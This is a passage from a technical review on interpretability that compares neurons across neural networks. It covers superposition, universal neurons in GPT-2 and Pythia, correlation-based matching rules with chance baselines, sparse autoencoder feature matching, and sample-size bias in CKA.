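The axes matter, but many sets of axes work. Giving networks the same early layers made their later axes agree more closely. Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of a trained network into a new one, froze them and trained the remaining layers from fresh random weights. Two shared blocks were enough for the later layers to match much more closely, both in a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The upper part of one ConvNeXt could also run on the lower part of another with less loss of accuracy, without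 anything to translate between them. Brown and colleagues suspected that the residual connections pass the early layers' axes on to later layers. But when they made the residual path of a ResNet-20 fully linear, the results stayed about the same, which counts against the linearity of that path as the cause.

### Giving neurons fixed roles

If a shared beginning helps, a designer might go further and build differences between neurons into the architecture, so that every training run assigns the same role to the same neuron. Bürgin and colleagues call this neuron identifiability and work out when it succeeds. They study layers whose weights have the form

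W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

Here W holds the trainable weights, F holds fixed numbers, and D holds the fixed factor that multiplies each trainable weight. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. F and D are the same in every run. A zero in D removes a connection's trainable part.

An example adapted from the paper shows why different wiring may not be enough. A layer has four inputs, but x₂ is always ε times x₁ and x₄ is always ε times x₃, with ε = 0.1, so the layer receives only two distinct signals. Neuron 1 connects to x₁ and x₄, and neuron 2 connects to x₂ and x₃. To respond to the signal in x₃ at full strength, neuron 2 needs a weight of 1. Neuron 1 receives that signal only through x₄, so it needs a weight of 10. Training tends to favor small weights, so neuron 2 should respond to that signal in every run, and neuron 1 to the other.

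If ε is 1, both neurons can reach both signals equally easily, so the difference in their wiring no longer determines which neuron does what. Real inputs contain a lot of overlap of this kind (a missing pixel is often easy to guess from its neighbors), which effectively preserves the symmetry on the inputs the network receives even though the weights are no longer symmetric. Bürgin and colleagues therefore expect that D alone will usually have little effect.

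Large fixed weights in F work better because they make functions close to a neuron's own fixed part easy for that neuron to represent and hard for the others. This effect depends on how far apart the fixed parts are along directions in which the inputs vary. With m neurons and k such directions, the minimum gap that the theory guarantees for random fixed weights shrinks in proportion to m^(−2/k). Multiplying the number of neurons by 100 shrinks it by about 9% if k is 100, but 10,000-fold if k is 1. This probably explains why fixing only the biases, one number per neuron, had failed in earlier work.

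Earlier designs with large fixed weights produced separately trained networks that still work when averaged without reordering their neurons, but these networks are less flexible. When the fixed part dominates, a small ReLU network stays close to one with random, untrained features, and Bürgin and colleagues prove that it can't approximate certain functions well. A developer also has to choose such a design before training, so it can't be added to two models that are already trained.

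### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Pairing neurons is only worthwhile if single neurons mean something. For several years, many interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside networks, assumed that single neurons mostly don't. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding".

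The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. For example, activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". "Dog" and "heart" together may look like "apple", but such confusion is tolerable if the concepts rarely occur together. Anthropic's researchers had studied the effect in a toy model that had to store 400 features with 30 neurons.

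Superposition would make neurons harder to match across networks. A network could pack its concepts into neurons in many almost equally good ways, so there would be no reason to expect one neuron's mixture of concepts to reappear in another network. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hoped these features would be easier to interpret than the neurons.

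*Finding neurons in a haystack* looked for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features with combinations of neurons, but middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some higher-level features of the context.

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a model direction that tracks entropy. The direction responds when a system gets warmer and sometimes when two gases mix, so the researcher calls it polysemantic.

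### The case for neurons in 2026

Cammarata, who helped find some of the original evidence for superposition and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread that evidence. Cammarata blames weak tools and older models for two 2023 results that had seemed especially damning. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In InceptionV1, an image network that early researchers studied closely, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

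For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each side a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and about 2–4% were not yet understood. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

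In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also for Goodfire, reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' activations to zero for each token raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

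The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. The alternative was random text, though, which makes the task easier than telling apart two similar passages. When the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones simulated from its description, at the strong end of its range, they reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. They still call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

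Shone and Dunlap, in a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. The "John" neuron shows why this can differ from the older picture based on inputs. It looks polysemantic because it activates on both password software and the Gospels, but it contributes the same name in both cases. An existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. Their 1% counts sampled cases, while Cammarata's 2–4% counts poles, so neither figure directly confirms the other.

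Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in January. Using a better method of estimating each unit's effect, they found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's handling of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons did as well as the autoencoder features. In the state-capital task, changing the strength of one neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 examples. This is stronger evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the neuron affects the model's answer. But the tasks are narrow, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

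If these findings hold up, neurons and the residual stream may need to be treated differently. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the pressure to compress is much greater. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons as well, because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

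### Larger models use more neurons per token

The reply inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tests whether Goodfire's sparsity result extends beyond one model. It covers 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, six of them mixtures of experts. For each model, the study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons had to stay active for each token. In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons rose all the same:

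| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure excludes one expert that processes every token, which its test left intact. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. A more efficient selection, which ranks all the neurons together, lowers this to 12%.

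Another doubt raised in the reply is that neurons in mixtures of experts look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study does not yet include this check for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

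This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job, since a model can use 286,000 neurons for a token even if each has a clear role. A separate study of the 90% figure is planned. But the reply does undermine the hope that legible neurons make a large model's computation short enough to follow. People outside the leading labs also don't know how far the findings apply to those labs' models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets this gap but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

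### Clear neurons without counterparts

The 2026 studies strengthen the case for comparing networks neuron by neuron, but they mostly examine what a neuron does within its own model. A neuron with one clear role may still have no counterpart in another network. For example, the small image network's general car neuron and the large network's neurons for particular cars could all be easy to interpret, yet no two of them would have the same role. Another language model might have separate, easily interpreted neurons for John the Ripper and the Gospel author, and neither would match Llama's "John" neuron across all the inputs that activate it.

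Cammarata's account of how neurons develop suggests how such differences could arise even between models of the same size. During training, a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things too. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a second training run, the "iy" neuron might get only as far as "diy", and a different neuron might detect the full phrase.

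## Pairing neurons by how they respond to the same inputs

Two neurons that do the same job in different networks should respond to the same inputs. Researchers can therefore look for counterparts by running the same inputs through both networks and comparing the neurons' responses, even though neither network's neurons come in a meaningful order. They did this with image networks in 2015 and, by 2026, with language models of around 30 billion parameters. They find counterparts, but the number depends a good deal on how they choose the pairs and what they accept as a good match.

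### The table of correlations

A researcher first runs n inputs through both networks and records an activation matrix for each, then compares every column of A's matrix with every column of B's. The usual comparison is the Pearson correlation. For neuron i of A and neuron j of B, it is

rᵢⱼ = (1/n) Σₜ (xᵢ(t) − x̄ᵢ)(yⱼ(t) − ȳⱼ) / (sᵢsⱼ)

Here xᵢ(t) and yⱼ(t) are the two neurons' activations for input t, x̄ᵢ and ȳⱼ are their averages over all inputs, and sᵢ and sⱼ are their standard deviations. The results form a table with a row for each neuron of A and a column for each neuron of B.

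Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, but this seems to matter little. In *Convergent Learning*, an early study of this kind, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) repeated their matching with mutual information, which detects any kind of dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses absolute values to catch partners with opposite signs.

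When two language models split the same text into different tokens, their activations don't line up token by token. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues cut the text only where both models have a token boundary. If one model splits "unhappily" into "un" and "happily" and the other splits it into "un", "happ" and "ily", the shared pieces are "un" and "happily". They then average each neuron's activation over the tokens in each piece, so each neuron has one value per piece.

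The computation grows with the number of inputs times the number of neuron pairs. Dravid and colleagues compared models with up to about 2 million neurons. Two models of that size form 4 trillion pairs, so computing the correlations over the study's 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ multiplications. The full table of correlations would fill about 16 terabytes at four bytes per entry, so Dravid and colleagues compute it in blocks and keep only the best candidates for each neuron.

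### Choosing the pairs

A small made-up table shows how the pairing rules differ. Network A's neurons 1 and 2 both respond to faces, and its neuron 3 responds to wheels. Network B has one face neuron, one wheel neuron, and a third neuron with no counterpart in A.

| | B1 (faces) | B2 (wheels) | B3 (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (faces) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A2 (faces) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 (wheels) | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

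The simplest rule gives each neuron of A its best match in B, whether or not another neuron has the same partner. The score is the average of these highest correlations, where p is the number of neurons in A:

s_best = (1/p) Σᵢ maxⱼ rᵢⱼ

In the example, A1 and A2 both match best with B1, and A3 matches best with B2, which gives a score of 0.80. B3 doesn't affect this score because no neuron in A matches best with it. Starting from B instead gives 0.63, because B3's best match is only 0.3, so the score depends on which network comes first.

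Best matching also favors wide networks. *Soft Matching Distance* gives an example with two three-neuron networks, X and Y, that have nothing in common, and a six-neuron network, Z, that contains a match for every neuron in X and Y. X and Y each score 1 against Z but 0 against each other, so a reader who saw only the two perfect scores would wrongly conclude that X and Y are similar.

Dravid and colleagues use a stricter version that keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. This pairs A1 with B1 and A3 with B2 but drops A2, even though A2 has a correlation of 0.8 with B1 and is clearly a face neuron too.

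One-to-one assignment works like the permutation distance described earlier, but picks the pairing π with the highest average correlation:

s_one = max over π of (1/p) Σᵢ rᵢ,π(ᵢ)

The Hungarian algorithm is the standard method for finding the best one-to-one pairing. In the example, it pairs A1 with B1, A3 with B2, and A2 with B3, for a score of 0.57. A2 and B3 have a correlation of 0.1 and are paired only because no other neurons are left. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens in real networks. For example, if one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, the sixth gets an almost unrelated partner. A version for layers of unequal width leaves the wider layer's extra neurons unpaired, but it favors wide networks in the same way as best matching.

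Soft matching handles unequal widths by letting a neuron divide itself among several partners. It comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods from suppliers to customers as cheaply as possible. Each of A's p neurons supplies 1/p of the goods, and each of B's q neurons receives 1/q. A plan P lists how much goes from each neuron to each other neuron, and the score is

s_soft = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ

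where no entry of P is negative, every row adds up to 1/p and every column adds up to 1/q. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) offers a simple reading of this number. If the entries of P are probabilities, the score is the expected correlation of a pair drawn at random from the plan.

Take B3 out of the example, so that A has three neurons and B has two. The best plan is:

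| | B1 (faces) | B2 (wheels) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (faces) | 1/3 | 0 |
| A2 (faces) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A3 (wheels) | 0 | 1/3 |

The score is 0.70. Half of A2 goes to the wheel neuron, although their correlation is only 0.2. This happens because the face neuron can take only half of the total, and A1 has already used most of that half. A share in the plan therefore isn't evidence that two neurons are related, so it makes sense to check their correlation too.

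The soft score is the same in both directions, and it gives X and Y 0.5 each against Z, which is more sensible than 1. But when both layers have the same width, soft matching normally gives the same pairs as one-to-one assignment, so it doesn't help with A2 in the original three-by-three table. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the method to networks of different depths by softly matching layers as well as neurons.

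### Matches that arise by chance

The best of many candidates can look good even if none of them is related to the neuron in question. Suppose the activations are independent noise. The correlation between two neurons over n inputs then varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The highest of m independent draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. So the best of m unrelated candidates has a correlation of about

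√(2 ln m / n)

One layer of GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, has 3,072 neurons. With that many candidates, the formula gives 0.40 for 100 inputs, 0.13 for 1,000 and 0.04 for 10,000. The formula runs a little high at this size, and the true average for 100 inputs is closer to 0.35. A best match of 0.4 from 100 inputs is therefore almost no evidence of a real match.

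Requiring two neurons to be each other's best match does not by itself rule out chance pairings. If both layers have m neurons and every correlation is independent noise, each entry in the table of correlations has a 1 in 2m − 1 chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. The table has m² entries, so about half the neurons would have a mutual best match by chance.

The formula treats activations as independent noise, which makes it too lenient for large datasets of real activations. With 98,304 candidates and 100 million tokens, it gives a threshold of 0.0005, which nearly any two neurons would pass. Neighboring tokens resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent inputs. Neurons with different functions can also correlate because both respond to something broad, such as a token's position in the text. Researchers therefore measure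 a baseline on the networks themselves.

Dravid and colleagues shuffled the order of one model's activations, so that each row described a different piece of text from the corresponding row in the other model, while every neuron kept its own range of activations. The number of mutual best matches fell to between about 20 and 100, even for large models. Independent noise would produce far more, with matches for about half the neurons. The number is presumably lower because neurons within a network correlate with each other, and a few of them are the best match for most neurons in the other network.

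Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, use a baseline that keeps the rows lined up but scrambles the neurons. They multiply a layer's activations by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to a random rotation. Each column of the result is a random mixture of the layer's neurons. They then find a neuron's best match among the mixtures, subtract it from the best match among the real neurons, and average over the set M of other models:

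excess correlation of i = (1/|M|) Σₘ (maxⱼ rᵢⱼ − maxⱼ r̄ᵢⱼ)

where r̄ᵢⱼ is the correlation with mixture j. A neuron with a best match of 0.85 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures has an excess of 0.60. If the mixtures reach 0.45, the excess is only 0.40, although the real counterpart is just as good. This baseline tests whether the other network's own neurons match better than arbitrary combinations of them do, which is a stricter question than whether the correlation could be an accident.

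### Counterparts in image networks

Li and colleagues trained four copies of an image network based on AlexNet from different random starting weights. All four classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation pictures correctly. In convolutional layers they treated each channel as one neuron, and they compared each layer only with the same layer in another copy. In the first layer, the best matches ranged from almost perfect to about 0.3. The share of neurons with no partner above 0.5 grew with depth, except at the last convolutional layer:

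| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Best matching and one-to-one assignment chose the same partner for most first-layer neurons, especially those with high correlations. When they disagreed, the one-to-one partner often had a much lower correlation, as with A2 in the example.

Li and colleagues had no rotated baseline, but *Soft Matching Distance* reports a similar test. It gradually rotates a layer from one trained network, from no rotation to a completely random one, and measures the soft matching score against another network throughout. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotation would have made no difference on average if the two networks' axes were unrelated. This happened in early and late layers, for two ResNet20 networks with different starting weights, for a ResNet20 and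 a VGG16, and for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

This is compatible with the finding of Brown and colleagues that trained networks' neurons mostly match less well than those of untrained networks, because the two studies compare trained networks with different things. Neurons can match better than random mixtures do even when training runs are far from all reaching the same set of neurons.

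### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues studied five GPT-2 small models and five GPT-2 medium models, which other researchers had trained from different starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four of the same size, across all layers. They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff they admit is arbitrary.

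In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, an open model from another family, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The copies of each model had the same architecture and training data, so Gurnee and colleagues regarded them as the most favorable case.

A neuron's best matches were similarly close in all four comparisons. On average, the similarity between a neuron and its best match was only 0.05 higher in the copy with the closest match than in the copy with the least close one, or 0.1 higher for universal neurons. Matched neurons also tended to lie at a similar depth. Most universal neurons had roles that are easy to describe. Many respond to one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have a dedicated neuron. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to a position in the text, or to a topic such as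 medicine.

Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model. For example, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Such a neuron clearly has a counterpart in another model, but the choice among the candidates is close to arbitrary.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training, using 5 million tokens as probe inputs. They judged universality separately for each pair of models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. After 100,000 of 400,000 training steps, 4.7% of neurons were universal, and after 300,000 steps, 5.7% were. Changing the cutoff affects the percentage much more than this extra training does. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons pass a cutoff of 0.4, and only 2.4% pass 0.6.

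Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and over 90% in the last two layers. The first checkpoint is too late to show when they appear. Dravid and colleagues looked earlier in training, counting mutual best matches between pairs of Pythia models. The two largest had more matches after 1,000 steps than at any later checkpoint. In the 410-million-parameter model, the count fell from 9,770 after 1,000 steps to 3,787 after 10,000, then stayed around 5,000 from 25,000 steps onward, so at least some early matches don't last.

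Nandan and colleagues also removed neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that removing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little, which is hard to believe. It would mean that GPT-2 small could work with about 2,100 of its 36,864 neurons, while even the smallest of the 23 models in the previous section needed about 14,000 per token. Dravid and colleagues also found that performance drops sharply without the matched neurons, but they don't confirm the second result, which needs replication.

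### Larger models

Gurnee and colleagues couldn't tell whether larger models would have fewer universal neurons. Dravid and colleagues have since compared language models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5), with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and image models with up to 5 billion. They paired models of about the same size from different families. The number of mutual best matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by about 60%.

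Bigger models also tend to train on more data, which could explain the trend. To rule this out, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, after equal amounts of training text:

| Model | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8% |
| Pythia-31M | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7% |
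| Pythia-70M | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The counts before training are a useful second baseline. They hardly grow with size, so the trend isn't just a result of having more candidates.

The matched share of neurons in Pythia-160M is 8.6% in this study and 1.3% in the one by Gurnee and colleagues. This study counts mutual best matches with no minimum correlation, while the earlier one required a large margin over the rotated layer. The two studies also used different amounts of text. A percentage of "shared neurons" therefore isn't a fixed property of a model and should be reported with the matching rule.

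A match in another model seems to be a good sign that a neuron has a clear role. Dravid and colleagues took a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript and used it to pick functions from a collection of code in several programming languages. The selection scored 0.98 out of 1 for agreement with the true labels, while an unmatched neuron that also activates on JavaScript scored 0.09. This is a single, chosen example, but *Complete or Sparse* found the same tendency more broadly. Across four image networks, neurons that responded more selectively had better matches in all twelve directed comparisons. The pattern also appeared between neurons recorded in the visual cortex of two macaques and, more weakly, in three small language models.

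Dravid and colleagues explain the falling share with a model based on superposition, in which only the most important features each have a neuron that represents little else, and the rest stay mixed. If the importance of the r-th feature falls as 1/r^β, with β above 1, the number of these clean neurons grows as N^(1/β), where N is the total number of neurons. The observed exponents would put β between about 1.4 and 2. The model treats unmatched neurons as mixtures, but if Cammarata's audits are right, many may be clear neurons with no counterpart.

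### Different computation, or the same computation divided differently

Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of what a network does. The low share doesn't show that the two networks compute different things, because correlation between single neurons falls quickly when networks divide the same features among their neurons differently.

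Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculate how quickly correlation falls as neurons mix more features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally strong. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and the closest neuron in another mixes n features equally, their correlation is 1/√n. For two features this is 0.71, as it was for network A and its rotated copy in the earlier example. For four it is 0.5, so a neuron could fail a cutoff of 0.5 even though the other network has all of its information. Correlation can also fall when both networks mix features. If one network groups features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best pairs share only one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

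To find out whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues built toy networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks with different starting weights stored many of the same features, but arranged them so differently that almost no neuron had a match scoring above 0.5 when the comparison covered only the shared features. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network to separate the features. Comparing the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons raised the soft matching score sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, to nearly 1 with 32. The score fell for networks with 8 neurons, possibly because they had stored fewer features in common.

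Results were more mixed in real networks. Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 image networks and compared them on 50,000 images. The autoencoders' features matched better than the neurons in the deep layers of both designs and in a middle layer of the ViT, but worse in the middle layer of ResNet50. One possible reason is that this layer's neurons were already fairly clean and the autoencoder only added errors. The true features of these networks are unknown, so an autoencoder might also raise the score by constructing new ones. With linear regression instead of matching, replacing the neurons in both networks with autoencoder features usually lowered the score.

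In a more direct check that needs no autoencoder, Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first layer, predictions using an average of 4.7 neurons were fairly good. In the second, predictions using an average of 2.5 neurons were nearly as good as those that could use all of them. This suggests that many of the unmatched neurons there belong to small groups that do a similar job in both networks. In layers 3 to 5, predictions were poor even when they could use every neuron. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks really differ in those layers or a weighted sum is too simple to capture the relationship.

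A low match rate can mean either that two networks distribute the same computation differently across their neurons or that they compute different things. If a few neurons in one network together predict the responses of an unmatched neuron in the other, the difference is probably in how the computation is distributed. If no combination predicts them, different computation is more likely, though not proven. Even neurons with highly correlated responses can affect the output differently, because their outgoing weights can differ.

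### Matching learned features

If the way a network splits its computation among neurons is arbitrary, a researcher can match the features of sparse autoencoders instead. But these features are also arbitrary to some extent, because training an autoencoder also begins from random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm to match the features of two autoencoders trained on the same activations of Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% were shared. The shared fraction tended to be larger for smaller models and smaller autoencoders.

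Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's autoencoder had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in almost every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between. The features that rarely recurred each had little effect on the model's predictions, but together they covered much the same set of directions in every run. The autoencoders therefore seem to have divided a shared region in different ways, much as Li and colleagues found for neurons.

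Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have identical directions and never be active together, or always be active together and have unrelated directions. Splitting is one common cause of such mismatches. For example, one autoencoder may have a single feature that another divides into two equally strong halves, each active on different inputs. All three features have the same direction, but the single feature's activation similarity with each half is only 0.71. Suvorikova and colleagues use a form of soft matching that gives more weight to strongly active features, and it matches half of the single feature to each of the two. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also testing whether removing each member of a matched pair has the same effect on the model's output. In the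 image model DINOv2, a larger share of pairs passed that test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

A crosscoder is a single autoencoder trained on both networks' activations at once. Each of its features has a direction in each network, so there is no need for a separate matching step. Like ordinary sparse autoencoders, crosscoders learn from activations recorded on real data. If that data never triggered a behavior, the crosscoder is unlikely to have a feature for it, whatever inputs researchers later use to compare the networks.

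## How the choice and number of inputs change the result

Two researchers can compare the same two networks with the same measure and get different scores because they used different inputs. Part of the difference is statistical, because a small set of inputs gives a noisy, and often biased, estimate of the score a very large set would give. The rest depends on what the inputs are, and collecting more of the same kind doesn't remove it.

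### Too few inputs for a wide layer

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear change to a layer. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every measure with this property breaks down once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs. If X and Y are n × p activation matrices of rank n, then for any third layer Z,

s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

The reason is easiest to see when p equals n. X and Y are then square and invertible, and the matrix A = X⁻¹Y turns one into the other, because XA = XX⁻¹Y = Y. A is invertible too, so the measure has to treat X and Y as the same layer, even if X comes from a trained network and Y from a random number generator. With more neurons than inputs, there are even more matrices A that would do. (Subtracting the column averages uses up one dimension, so for centered activations the trouble starts at n − 1 neurons.)

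More data can't always fix this, because some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has images. Measures that ignore only rotations and uniform scaling avoid the problem, because rotation doesn't change the dot products between inputs. These measures treat two layers as identical only if their tables of dot products, XXᵀ, match up to scale.

Linear regression has the same weakness when there are at least as many predictor neurons as inputs. A weighted sum of those neurons can then usually reproduce any set of values on those inputs exactly. A test of whether several neurons in one network jointly predict a neuron in another should therefore score the prediction on inputs not used to fit it.

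### Why small samples raise CKA

CKA stays well defined for wide layers, but it comes out too high when the sample of inputs is small. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the pairs in which an input is compared with itself, because every input resembles itself in both networks, whatever the networks compute.

Two layers of pure noise show how large the effect can be. Give each layer p neurons, all with a variance of 1. Each diagonal entry of XXᵀ is then about p, while the other entries average zero and have a typical size of √p. The n diagonal entries contribute about np² to the sum of squares, and the roughly n² others contribute about n²p. Only the diagonals agree between the two layers, so

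CKA ≈ np² / (np² + n²p) = p / (p + n)

For layers of 512 neurons, unrelated noise gives these scores:

| Inputs | CCA (mean squared correlation) | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 513 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Real layers usually do better than this, because their activations vary mainly along far fewer directions than they have neurons. The effective number of directions is

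d = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the layer's principal directions. For real layers, d takes the place of p in the formula for CKA. A layer with 512 neurons and a d of 25 would have a chance score of 0.2 on 100 inputs.

The standard correction, from 2012, leaves out the pairs in which an input meets itself. Let K̃ and H̃ be XXᵀ and YYᵀ with zeros on their diagonals, and let **1** be a column of ones. The corrected version of CKA's numerator is

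S(X, Y) = [tr(K̃H̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀH̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK̃H̃**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms have the effect of subtracting averages. Also using S(X, X) and S(Y, Y) in the denominator gives a much less biased but often noisier CKA. However, Xiong and colleagues prove that no formula can estimate CKA or squared Procrustes distance without bias from a limited sample.

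### How fast the error shrinks

Centered kernel distance (CKD) avoids the problem by subtracting where CKA divides:

CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y)

after scaling each layer's table by its number of neurons. Xiong and colleagues also leave out the pairs in which a neuron meets itself in the first two terms, which makes the whole estimate unbiased. In exchange, CKD depends on scale, so multiplying one network's activations by ten changes the distance. They present it as a quantity with a tractable theory and don't recommend it over other measures in general.

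Their main result bounds the variance of the estimate:

Var < C · (CKD² · ε + ε²), where ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems, and C depends on how extreme the activations get. The first term approaches zero as the two systems become alike, so the error shrinks faster for similar systems. With 1,000 neurons from each, ε is 0.012 for 100 inputs, 0.003 for 1,000 and 0.0021 for 10,000. It cannot fall below 0.002, however many inputs are used. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons about equal.

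That advice suits brain recordings, where the neurons are a small sample of a larger population. Someone who wants to compare only two particular networks, and has every neuron of both, has no sampling error from neurons, so more inputs keep helping. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) found that 10,000 varied pictures were enough to accurately estimate linear CKA for a dataset the size of ImageNet.

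The complexity of the inputs doesn't appear in the rate at all, which is surprising. Compare the task of mapping out how a single neuron responds to every possible input. If the inputs vary in D independent ways, the error of such a map falls only as

n^(−2β / (2β + D))

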